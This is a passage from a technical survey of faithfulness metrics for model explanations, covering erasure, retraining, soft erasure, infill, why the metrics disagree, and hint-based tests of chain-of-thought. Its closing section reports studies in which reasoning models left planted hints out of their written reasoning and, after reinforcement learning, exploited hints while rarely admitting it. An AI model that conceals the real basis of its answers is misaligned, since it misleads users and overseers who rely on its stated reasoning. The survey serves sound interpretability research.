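- Zeroing replaces each word's vector with zeros.
- Marginalizing uses a language model to propose words for the gaps and combines the predictions over the proposals.

Every method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. Masking and blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. Slicing out was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zeroing was up to 10.45 points worse than masking for BERT.

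Accuracy with marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method, which is surprising because marginalizing produces the most natural text. But accuracy may be a poor measure of abnormality. If a language model fills a gap in a film review with "dull" or "superb", the new word adds evidence that the original review didn't contain, so a model can process the filled-in text normally and still give the wrong answer.

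### Training on erased text

Hase and colleagues' main remedy, Counterfactual Training, makes erased text familiar to the model by adding a second copy of every example to each training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. They chose the words at random because running an explanation method on every training example would have taken too much computation.

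The remedy made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on erased text and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The training also changed the explanation scores considerably. The table gives scores in percentage points for four ways of choosing a rationale. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Random search tries many random selections of words and keeps the best-scoring one. Parallel local search starts from ten random selections and changes each step by step as long as its score improves.

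| Method | SNLI sufficiency, ordinary training | SNLI sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | BoolQ comprehensiveness, ordinary training | BoolQ comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 16.80 | 12.20 |

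For a model with ordinary training, random search found fragments of SNLI sentence pairs that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. After Counterfactual Training, the best fragments from the search left the model about 15 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that abnormal inputs make it easier to find words that push the probability towards 1 or 0. They warn against preferring the ordinary model for its better explanation scores, which come from unintended behaviour on abnormal inputs.

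They recommend that anyone who intends to compute importance scores use Counterfactual Training together with blocking attention, masking or slicing out. If retraining is not possible, they recommend only blocking attention or masking. They do not claim that the training removes all influence of the prior and the seed.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of erasure. During fine-tuning, they left half the examples in each batch intact and masked a random share of the text, from 0 to 100 percent, in the other half. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way were as accurate on intact text as ordinary ones. When the input is nothing but placeholders, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label, and only the models trained with masking did.

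They also tested directly whether masked text was still abnormal. Their statistical test compares the model's internal activations on a text with the usual range on validation texts, and flags the text if the activations fall outside that range. Masked texts passed consistently only when the model had undergone masked fine-tuning. The researchers note that passing cannot prove a text is normal. For a few datasets, the test still flagged texts in which every word was masked.

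Madsen and colleagues then measured faithfulness by masking the most important words, ranking the remaining words again, and masking more. The repeated ranking helps to reveal redundant reasons. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words. On SST-2, a method that masks one word at a time scored 51.6 on this comparison, while the plain gradient scored 12.2. The repair helped the one-word method by making masked input normal for the model, but the method also resembles the test used to score it.

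Masked fine-tuning requires roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and training the larger model was sometimes unstable on two synthetic tasks. The method works only for models that already have a mask placeholder, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Models that write refusals and moderation decisions usually lack one. For those, Madsen and colleagues suggest stating in the prompt that some words are redacted, and they leave proper training for future work.

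The method also requires the developer to deploy the model trained on masked text. A tester who trains a separate copy is again measuring a different model, though one more similar to the deployed model than the one ROAR produces. Even if the two models are equally accurate, they may rely on different words. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use this method.

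Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts erased, up to a fixed share. During the test, they erase a random part of the rationale without exceeding that share. Because the erasures in training are random, the copy cannot learn labels from which parts are missing, and the same copy can be used to test all attribution methods.

To check the new method, they added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so an accurate metric should rank the noisier versions lower. Scores ran from −1 for a perfect ordering to +1 for a fully reversed one. In one test on small photographs, plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both nearly reversed the true order, while the new method scored −0.60. On SST-2, plain removal already scored −1.00 when averaged over rationale lengths, which left no room for improvement. A film review with missing words may be less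 abnormal to a text model than a photograph with missing pixels is to an image model. The test was also easy, because a good explanation and a noisy copy of it usually differ more than the outputs of different attribution methods do.

### Erasing part of each word

In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed soft erasure, which blanks out part of each word's vector and needs no retraining. Because it resembles dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, it may disrupt models less than removing a whole word does.

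Zhao and Aletras compared soft and ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency by their diagnosticity, which is how often a metric rates an attribution method's explanation as more faithful than random importance values for the same text. On four datasets, soft comprehensiveness rated the method's explanation as more faithful 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent.

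The improvement is consistent, but diagnosticity is still low. A metric that picked at random and never produced a tie would be right half the time. Ties count as failures, and scores that replace negative drops with zero may produce many of them, which could explain some of the poor results. Diagnosticity also assumes that attribution methods beat random numbers, but Hooker and colleagues found that they often did not for images. It does not show whether half-blanked vectors are normal inputs for the model.

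Soft erasure cannot help much in testing a cited principle. It needs a graded importance score for every word, but a moderation model that cites Rule 3 only indicates that this rule counted and the others did not. If the tester gives the words of Rule 3 an importance of 1 and everything else 0, soft comprehensiveness sets the rule's vectors to zero, which Hase and colleagues found to be among the more disruptive replacements. The tester also needs access to the vectors, which companies that offer a model only through a prompt do not provide.

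### Filling the gap with other text

Another repair is to replace the erased words with ordinary ones. A language model can write them, as in the marginalizing method, but it must run for every gap, and Hase and colleagues found that this took too much computation to use during training. The new text can also preserve the reason the tester meant to remove. If a model fills in "She lives at ..." it will probably write another street address. The post would then still break Rule 3, the probability of REMOVE would stay at 0.92, and the address would have a comprehensiveness of zero even if the model being tested depended on it completely.

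In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use a version that takes less computation, called retrieval infill. They replace words with words from other examples, excluding any that point to a particular label. This keeps the length of the text but not its grammar, so the result is still abnormal, though in a different way from a shortened text. In their example, the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

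They compared deletion with infill on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each explanation, they kept the top 20 percent of words and erased the rest, then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beat. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate across 55 percent, the threshold they treat as positive evidence. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with infill. For a Qwen model on the same data, the win rates were 77.3 and 77.5 percent.

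Deletion usually gave higher win rates than infill on short texts, but infill gave higher win rates for most models on long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the result on long reviews to the damage done by deleting most of the text. They recommend reporting results from both methods and treating a gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

The random selections are at least as useful as the infill, because testing them makes the input abnormal in the same way as testing the real explanation. When Basu and Chakraborty extended the method to written reasoning steps, they compared its results with raw ERASER scores in 120 combinations of model, task and metric. The two disagreed in 44 percent of the combinations, and in 92 percent of these disagreements only the raw score was favorable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model classifying film reviews, the raw comprehensiveness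 score was high, at 0.86, but the selected steps beat random ones only 20 percent of the time, so most of that score came from removing any text at all rather than those particular steps.

### Small changes instead of removal

Some researchers avoid removing text. Zhao and Aletras describe a 2022 measure by Yin and colleagues called sensitivity, which adds noise to the vectors of the words in the rationale and finds the smallest amount of noise that changes the prediction. If the decision depends heavily on those words, a little noise should be enough. A companion measure, stability, compares the model's predictions on inputs with similar meanings.

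Small changes keep the input closer to normal, but they measure how easily a disturbance to the address can overturn the decision, while the user wants to know what the model would have decided without the address. A model with a probability of 0.51 for REMOVE may change its verdict after slight noise almost anywhere in the post. Finding the smallest noise that overturns the decision also takes many runs and requires access to the model's vectors. Stability rests on the assumption that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs, which Ju and colleagues, whom Zhao and Aletras also cite, called risky in 2022.

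### Which repairs the toolkits adopted, and whether rankings change

At least one general toolkit has adopted soft erasure. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ordinary scores with soft ones because complete removal gives inaccurate measurements. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) instead supplies insertion and deletion, two older measures that track the output as a tester adds or removes words in order of importance. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) averages two hard and two soft scores into one number, so readers cannot tell whether soft erasure changed anything.

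Correcting the scores changes the ranking of the methods, mostly in the middle. In Hase and colleagues' full comparison of eight methods on SNLI, LIME rose from seventh place on sufficiency to fourth after Counterfactual Training. It overtook Anchors, and the difference between the two was larger than the statistical uncertainty both before and after. Parallel local search came first both times, as expected, because it searches for selections that maximize the score itself. On BoolQ, LIME and random search swapped places on comprehensiveness, but their margins of error overlapped both before and after.

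Zhao and Aletras found a clearer reversal. DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a blank input, ranked fourth of five attribution methods under ordinary comprehensiveness and first under the soft version. Integrated gradients fell from first to fourth. The soft scores ranged only from 0.514 to 0.561, so that ranking may not be reliable.

The EvalxNLP results show how hard it is to compare published rankings. On film reviews, the plain gradient had the best soft scores on both measures, and LIME had the worst soft comprehensiveness. LIME had beaten the gradient on both measures in the ERASER benchmark. But Dhaini and colleagues used a different model and did not report ordinary scores beside the soft ones, so the soft scores may not have caused the reversal. They call DeepLift the strongest method for faithfulness, particularly on the soft scores, but their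 figures rank it seventh of eight on soft comprehensiveness.

### Deleting a numbered rule from a prompt

Deleting a whole rule from a policy leaves a readable document. The other four rules still make sense, and a platform could adopt a policy without a rule on home addresses. The model's decision under the shorter policy is therefore meaningful in a way that its response to a row of placeholders is not. This argument is based on the form of the text, and deleting the rule also changes three other features of the prompt.

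The first is the numbering. If the tester deletes Rule 3 without renumbering, the list runs 1, 2, 4, 5, and a model might treat the gap as a sign that someone repealed a rule. If the tester renumbers the list, undeclared advertising becomes Rule 3, and a model that still cites Rule 3 is now citing a different rule. Suppose that another invented model gives REMOVE a probability of 0.92 under the full policy, 0.40 with the gap and 0.70 after renumbering. The comprehensiveness of Rule 3 is then 0.52 with the gap and 0.22 after renumbering, although the two versions differ only in their numerals.

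Deletion also shortens the prompt. Removing one line out of five makes little difference, but real rules often include definitions and exceptions, and a long Rule 3 might make up most of the policy. Deleting it would then move the remaining rules much closer to the post. Basu and Chakraborty's results on long reviews suggest that deletion can cause more distortion when it removes a larger share of a long text.

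The third change is that the model falls back on its default behaviour, which can hide its reliance on the rule. Hase and colleagues' argument about random seeds applies less here, because the model learned that behaviour. The tester should therefore not attribute a small drop to an abnormal input.

Default behaviour can also distort the probabilities themselves, because an instruction-following model can give answers other than REMOVE or KEEP. If the tester deletes the whole policy to get a baseline, the model may become likely to respond by asking which rules apply. This lowers the probability of REMOVE, even if REMOVE is still more likely than KEEP. Comparing REMOVE only with KEEP would avoid this distortion. Basu and Chakraborty reduce a similar problem by keeping the instruction in their baseline and leaving only the text empty.

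Training on erased text is hard to apply to policies. Hase and colleagues give the erased copy of each example the same label as the original, which is reasonable for training a model to guess a review's sentiment from a few words. But deleting Rule 3 changes the correct decision on the Whitlock post from REMOVE to KEEP. Keeping the old label would train the model to remove addresses whether or not the policy forbids them, which is the habit the test is supposed to detect. The trainer would have to work out a new label for every shortened policy, and the resulting model would probably follow written rules more closely than the model in use.

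Hase and colleagues also didn't test erasing the part of the prompt where a policy would go. In four of their datasets, each example has a question or claim and a document to check it against. They never erased the question or claim, because it determines how the model should read the document, as a policy does for a post. Basu and Chakraborty's experiments are closer to this case because they include models trained to follow instructions, but they erased 80 percent of the words in the text being classified and none of the instruction. Their results show that such models can be sensitive to the method of erasure, but not how large the effect would be for one deleted rule. Deleting an irrelevant rule of similar length gives a first estimate. If removing the rule on undeclared advertising lowers the probability of REMOVE by 0.03, a drop of 0.04 after removing Rule 3 is hardly evidence that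 the model used Rule 3.

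## Why the metrics disagree with each other, 2020 to 2026

Two testers who erase the same words from the same post can still disagree about which explanation is more faithful if they score the model's response differently. In an invented example, the moderation model again gives REMOVE a probability of 0.92 for the Whitlock post, and two attribution methods each highlight some of the words in the post.

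| Source of the highlighted words | Probability of REMOVE with them erased | Probability of REMOVE with only them kept |
|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Method Q | 0.55 | 0.90 |

One tester checks only whether the verdict flips and chooses P, because erasing P's words turns REMOVE into KEEP and erasing Q's words does not. Another computes sufficiency, where lower is better, and chooses Q, which scores 0.02 to P's 0.62. The flip test also depends on the model's starting probability for REMOVE. If that had been 0.99 and each erasure had lowered it by as much as it does here, neither would have flipped the verdict.

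Researchers need evidence about the metrics to choose between them. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones, as Shanklin and colleagues summarize it. Zhao and Aletras's measure of diagnosticity works the same way. Such a test can identify a metric that measures almost nothing, but it cannot settle a dispute like the one over P and Q, because two metrics may both score faithful explanations above random ones and still rank two real explanations in opposite orders.

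In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the paper found that metrics for saliency, the importance of parts of an input, do not all measure the same notion of fidelity.

### Explanations of a fooled classifier

Some of the disagreement comes from metrics that erase nothing. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, start from adversarial examples, which are texts with small edits that change a classifier's verdict. For instance, a user might write "l33ch" instead of "leech" and so get the insult-driven moderation model to keep the post. Manna and Sett argue that if the verdict changed, the model's reasoning must have changed too, so a faithful explanation of the edited text should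 differ from the explanation of the original. They call the size of that difference adversarial sensitivity:

d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

Here τ is a rank correlation between the two explanations' orderings of the words by importance. The value of d is 0 if the orderings are the same, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if one reverses the other.

They attacked two classifiers, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, on film reviews, news articles and tweets that might be hateful. One attack swapped words for near-synonyms, another misspelled words, and a third changed details such as names, places and numbers. They kept only the adversarial examples for which the classifier gave its new label a probability of at least 0.70. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews, with adversarial sensitivity measured under the word-swapping attack. SHAP estimates a word's importance from its effect in many combinations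 with other words. The "× input" methods multiply a gradient by the word's representation.

| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Adversarial sensitivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
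| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The six methods ranked in the same order on comprehensiveness and sufficiency here, but the plain gradient fell from fourth place to last on adversarial sensitivity. The metrics disagreed more sharply about gradient × input with DistilBERT, where it had the worst comprehensiveness of the six methods, 0.17, but an adversarial sensitivity of 0.71, close to SHAP's 0.76.

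Manna and Sett present adversarial sensitivity as a necessary test, which can reject an unfaithful method but cannot prove that a method is faithful. The score is poor even at rejecting unfaithful methods. A method that assigned random importance to every word would rank the words of the original and edited texts in unrelated orders, and so would score about 0.5. That is far above the plain gradient's 0.17 and about level with integrated gradients, so the test would reject the gradient but pass the random method. Manna and Sett did not include a random method in their comparison.

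Scores well above 0.5 mean that the order of importance partly reversed, which a change of sign could explain. LIME gives a word a positive weight if it supports the predicted class and a negative weight if it counts against that class. When an edit flips the prediction for a review from positive to negative, the weight of "superb" also goes from positive to negative, even if the classifier treats the word the same way. On the news articles, which have more than two possible classes, sensitivity fell for every method except the plain gradient. This fits the explanation, since a word that counts against one topic need not support another, but the experiment did not test whether sign changes were the cause.

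The attacks may also favor some attribution methods, such as LIME. LIME works by removing words, and the word-level attack also removes each word in turn and records the effect on the prediction to decide which words to swap. Manna and Sett repeat an objection by Ju and colleagues that erasure metrics mostly measure how closely an attribution method resembles the metric, but the objection partly applies to Manna and Sett's own test.

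### Two metrics for written explanations

The metrics disagree at least as often when the explanation is a written paragraph. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, had four language models from 2024 answer questions and explain their answers. Each of two published metrics then labeled every explanation faithful or unfaithful.

LExT, a framework by Shailya and colleagues (2025), supplies one of the metrics, which averages three scores:

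- The model writes questions based on its explanation, and the score is the share that it then judges answerable from the explanation.
- The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer and reads the new version. The score is 1 if its answer changes and 0 if it does not.
- The model names the five words that mattered most. The tester removes them all, and the score is 0 unless the model recognizes that it now has too little information. If it does, the tester removes the words one at a time and counts how often the model still reports too little information.

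An average is not a verdict, so Dhaini and colleagues labeled an explanation faithful if its average reached the 75th percentile for its dataset.

The other metric adapts a self-consistency check from a 2024 paper by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support another answer, then answers the question again in a new session, given the edited explanation. The explanation counts as faithful only if the model switches to that other answer.

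On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the two labels conflicted for 48.3 percent of the explanations on average, or about 150 of 310. The rate ranged from 35.8 percent for Mistral 7B to 54.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Across all six datasets, the average was 50.4 percent.

Two unrelated labels would produce a disagreement rate near one half if either of them split the explanations evenly. Dhaini and colleagues' table of disagreements does not include how many explanations each metric passed, so the reported rate cannot be compared with chance. The cut-off should put about a quarter of the explanations in the faithful group, but on ECQA, LExT labeled an average of 104 explanations (34 percent) faithful that the self-consistency check labeled unfaithful. Many explanations must therefore have tied at the cut-off, and part of the disagreement reflects where the researchers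 set it.

The result is still surprising because one of the three LExT scores is nearly the same test as the self-consistency check. In both, the model rewrites its explanation and the tester records whether the answer changes. The self-consistency check also requires a minimal edit and a switch to one particular answer.

Both metrics also test only whether a model follows an explanation in its prompt, but the original answer may have had another cause. A model that follows any text in its prompt will pass the self-consistency check on every explanation it writes, including its post-rationalizations. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that neither metric directly reveals the process behind an answer and recommend reporting disagreement as measurement uncertainty.

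They also conclude that the two metrics differ in a consistent direction within each dataset, whichever model wrote the explanations. Their counts support this for ECQA, e-SNLI and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), where LExT was the more generous metric in every conflict. In the other three datasets, the direction reversed for at least one model. On SNARKS, a sarcasm test, LExT was more generous in 83 of 88 conflicts for Mistral 7B but in only 16 of 99 for the smaller Llama model.

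The choice of metric affected how accurately models answered questions. Dhaini and colleagues put six solved examples with explanations into each model's prompt and measured its accuracy on the remaining questions. On GSM8K, choosing the explanations that LExT rated most faithful raised average accuracy by 7.3 points compared with choosing at random. Choosing by the self-consistency check left the average almost unchanged, because a gain of 37.1 points for the large Llama model offset a loss of 40.5 points for Mistral 7B. With LExT, Mistral 7B lost only 5.7 points.

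### A reversal without any noise

Shanklin and colleagues show that two metrics can conflict even when every measurement is exact, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either metric is inaccurate. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and some input, the metrics rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A tie under either metric does not count.

Their proof uses a toy model with four features, A, B, C and D. The model gives a score of 20 when all four are present, and dividing the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three explanations assign these importance values:

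| Explanation | A | B | C | D | Two highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A and B |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | B and C |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C and D |

To compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the tester treats the two features with the highest importance values as the rationale. The proof also uses explanation infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues in 2019, which measures the error in the importance values themselves. The tester removes each feature in turn, squares the difference between the drop in the score and the feature's importance value, and averages the squares. For the second explanation, the differences are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5.

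| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Score without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 6 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 0 |
| B and C | 7 | 5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 25.5 |
| C and D | 6 | 1 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 28 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on exactly one metric. The first has the best infidelity because its importance values match the single-feature drops perfectly. Those drops don't show that C and D can replace each other, like the two insults in Carton and colleagues' comment. Removing either one lowers the score by at most 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19, so C and D have the best comprehensiveness. B and C have the best sufficiency because they preserve more of the score on their own than the other two pairs,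 though they keep only 7 of the 20 points.

The model, the input and the method of removal are all fixed in this example, so nothing in it is uncertain. However, Shanklin and colleagues designed it to produce the reversals, so it shows that the metrics can conflict, but not how often they do on real text.

### What each metric specifies

Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric as a combination of three choices, which together they call a specification:

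- The comparison is the set of altered inputs on which the tester runs the model.
- The assessment determines which response to an altered input counts in the explanation's favor, and by how much.
- The aggregation combines the assessments into one score.

In their notation, slightly simplified, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(s(x), s(x′)) ], with x′ drawn from ν

where s(x) is the model's score for the original input, s(x′) is its score for an altered input, ν is the comparison, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. The explanation has to enter somewhere, either by determining which inputs the tester tries or by determining what response counts as a success.

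They rewrote eight published metrics in this form. In the table, PGI and PGU stand for the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features.

| Metric | Altered input | What counts in the explanation's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation infidelity | The input with specified changes | The importance values predict the change in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all of one size | The summed importance of a set rises and falls with the drop in the score |
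| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | The score falls |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features altered, at several lengths | The score falls |
| PGI | Top-ranked features disturbed by noise | The score changes in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored to a blurred copy | The score is high, preferably early on |
| PGU | All other features disturbed by noise | The score barely changes |

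Seven of the eight metrics take an average, and faithfulness correlation takes a correlation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single altered input, so their average is just one result. Comprehensiveness removes the cited reasons from the input and rates the explanation higher when the model's score falls. Sufficiency keeps only the cited reasons and rates the explanation higher when the score does not fall. AOPC uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness but repeats the comparison for explanations of several lengths.

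Whether a metric measures a fall in probability or any change can matter for a cited rule. If deleting Rule 3 raises the probability of REMOVE from 0.92 to 0.99, perhaps because the rule contains an exception for landlords, comprehensiveness is −0.07. A metric that counted changes in either direction would report a dependence of 0.07. The negative score is better when the model cites the rule as grounds for removal, because the model used the rule as a reason to keep the post.

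The infidelity and faithfulness correlation metrics require an importance value for each feature, which a model doesn't provide when it cites a principle such as Rule 3. Testers must therefore use metrics that work with a selected rationale, such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Three readings of the disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of the conflict. First, people may hold rival concepts of faithfulness. One person might require that the model use the stated reason in its internal computation, while another requires only that removing the reason lower the score. Second, people may share one concept that is too general to apply until they decide exactly what an explanation claims, so that each metric specifies the concept differently. Third, the metrics may be noisy measures of the same quantity, in which case researchers would look for the most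 accurate one and expect the good ones to converge.

All eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy and are not based on rival concepts. Each metric can also be rewritten as a specification that ranks explanations exactly as the metric does. Shanklin and colleagues infer that the metrics disagree because they define different quantities, not because they estimate the same one with different errors.

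They support this with an argument that does not depend on the eight metrics. Only a definite claim can be accurate, and a highlighted phrase isn't one. A reader can take the phrase to be something the decision depended on, or to be enough to support the decision by itself. A list of importance values is even more ambiguous, because a reader may take it as a set of predictions, a ranking or a way of picking the top few words. The tester can determine which claim to check only by knowing how the explanation will be used.

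This argument is persuasive, but the evidence from the eight metrics is weaker than it looks. The framework includes only metrics that assess a model through its scores on the original and altered inputs. This excludes metrics that examine the model's internal workings, so the eight metrics share a standard partly because of how they were selected. The framework also excludes retraining tests such as ROAR, which change the model as well as the input. It covers attribution scores and selected rationales, but Shanklin and colleagues place the unfaithful written reasoning that Turpin and colleagues studied in 2023 outside its scope. It therefore does not explain the disagreement on ECQA, although the exact claim of a written paragraph is at least as open to interpretation as that of a highlighted phrase.

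The argument that noise does not explain the disagreement also has a gap. Reproducing a metric's formula exactly does not show that the formula measures what its designers intended. Comprehensiveness is meant to show what a model would do without a piece of evidence, and deleting the text is one imperfect way to test that. If the model reacts to the broken sentence that deletion leaves, the score is exact but does not isolate the effect of removing the evidence. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle whether the choice of what replaces the erased text is part of the metric's specification or part of the measurement.

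Comparisons with random explanations indicate that measurement error is common. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency accurately measured two different properties, each should usually distinguish a good explanation from a random one on the property it measures. In Zhao and Aletras's test, both did so less than half the time, though the metrics may not have caused every failure. Basu and Chakraborty found reasoning steps that had a high comprehensiveness score but usually failed to beat random steps on the same metric, so a difference in how the metrics are defined cannot explain the conflict.

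The evidence supports both explanations. Different specifications account for the reversals in the toy model, which has no noise, while abnormal inputs and arbitrary cut-offs add error on real text. Shanklin and colleagues treat a metric's reliability as separate from the choice of what to measure. A tester with good reasons to use comprehensiveness still needs to compare the score with random erasures. Even a metric that easily beats random explanations may measure the wrong thing for the person reading the explanation.

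### Models whose reasons the researcher knows

Researchers can separate measurement error from differences in specification by testing the metrics on a model whose reasons are known in advance. For example, they could train or edit the moderation model to remove a post if and only if it contains the word "Elm". A metric that then failed to rate an explanation highlighting "Elm" above one highlighting "leech" would be in error. Artificial data like Hooker and colleagues' gives weaker evidence, because a model trained on it might not use all the informative features.

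This check works for a single planted reason. When several reasons interact, even complete knowledge of the model does not produce one correct ranking of them. Shanklin and colleagues give a lending example in which every effect on an applicant's log-odds of default is known. Log-odds are a rescaled probability on which separate effects add up. A short credit history and high utilization (borrowing most of the available credit) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

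The lender may name two reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with Baseline Shapley, which splits a joint effect between the factors that produce it. Credit history and utilization get 2 each, so the notice lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

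Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also choose different pairs, as simple arithmetic shows. All four factors together contribute 9.5.

| Two reasons named | Drop when both are corrected (comprehensiveness) | Drop when only these two remain (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 |
| Missed payments and utilization | 7 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilization | 4 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |

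Missed payments and inquiries have the best sufficiency, because together they account for the largest effect without any other factors. Missed payments and utilization have the best comprehensiveness. Measuring this model better would not decide between the pairs, because the table already contains everything relevant about the model.

Shanklin and colleagues instead consider the purpose of the notice. If it should help applicants find errors and improve their records, that is a reason not to divide joint effects among factors. They do not conclude that a lender should always rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so the notice might omit both.

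The same choice arises with the notice "Removed under Rule 3". A user deciding whether to appeal needs to know whether the post would have stayed up if Rule 3 had not applied, which comprehensiveness measures. A platform considering whether to drop its other four rules needs to know whether Rule 3 alone would still lead to removal, which sufficiency measures. A tester who reports either score has to state whether the citation is supposed to mean that Rule 3 was necessary for the removal or that it was enough on its own.

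## From highlighted words to written reasons and citations, 2023 to 2026

Both scores can be computed only for a reason in the model's input, because the tester has to remove that reason or remove everything else. A written explanation is part of the output. Suppose the moderation model removes the Whitlock post and adds, "This post publishes a private person's home address without her consent." That sentence did not exist when the model processed the post and the policy, so deleting it afterwards cannot change the verdict.

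An early approach, in Ambsdorf's (2022) master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, still relied on the input. The thesis studied models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, and it proposed versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness based on how relevant input features are to the explanation. Another score, Attribution-Similarity, checks whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same parts of the question and the image. Ambsdorf removed redundant inputs from the component that writes the explanation, so that it had to rely on what the answering component passed on, and expected faithfulness to rise. Attribution-Similarity rose on only one of the two datasets, and there only for text, not images. The adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores did not necessarily change with it. Even if every score had improved, the explanations could still have been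 false, because an explanation can draw on the same words as the answer and misstate how those words affected the answer.

Researchers have since used three substitutes for erasing the explanation. They add something to the prompt that could influence the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, they cut or edit the reasoning the model writes before its answer, or they erase the source passage the answer cites.

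### Planting an influence

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). For example, they attributed a suggested answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before answering, did not mention it.

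*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version of the test in which the tester records the model's answer to a question, picks a different answer at random, adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and runs the model again. The test counts only the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer, and the chain of thought passes if it mentions the hint.

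That restriction means the tester knows one reason for the answer in advance, since removing the hint restores the old answer. The test therefore shows whether an explanation omits a reason that mattered, while a comprehensiveness score shows whether a stated reason mattered. A chain of thought could mention the hint and pass even if every other reason in it were invented.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran the test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily a complete one. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. When this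 training taught models to exploit hints more often, their chains mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

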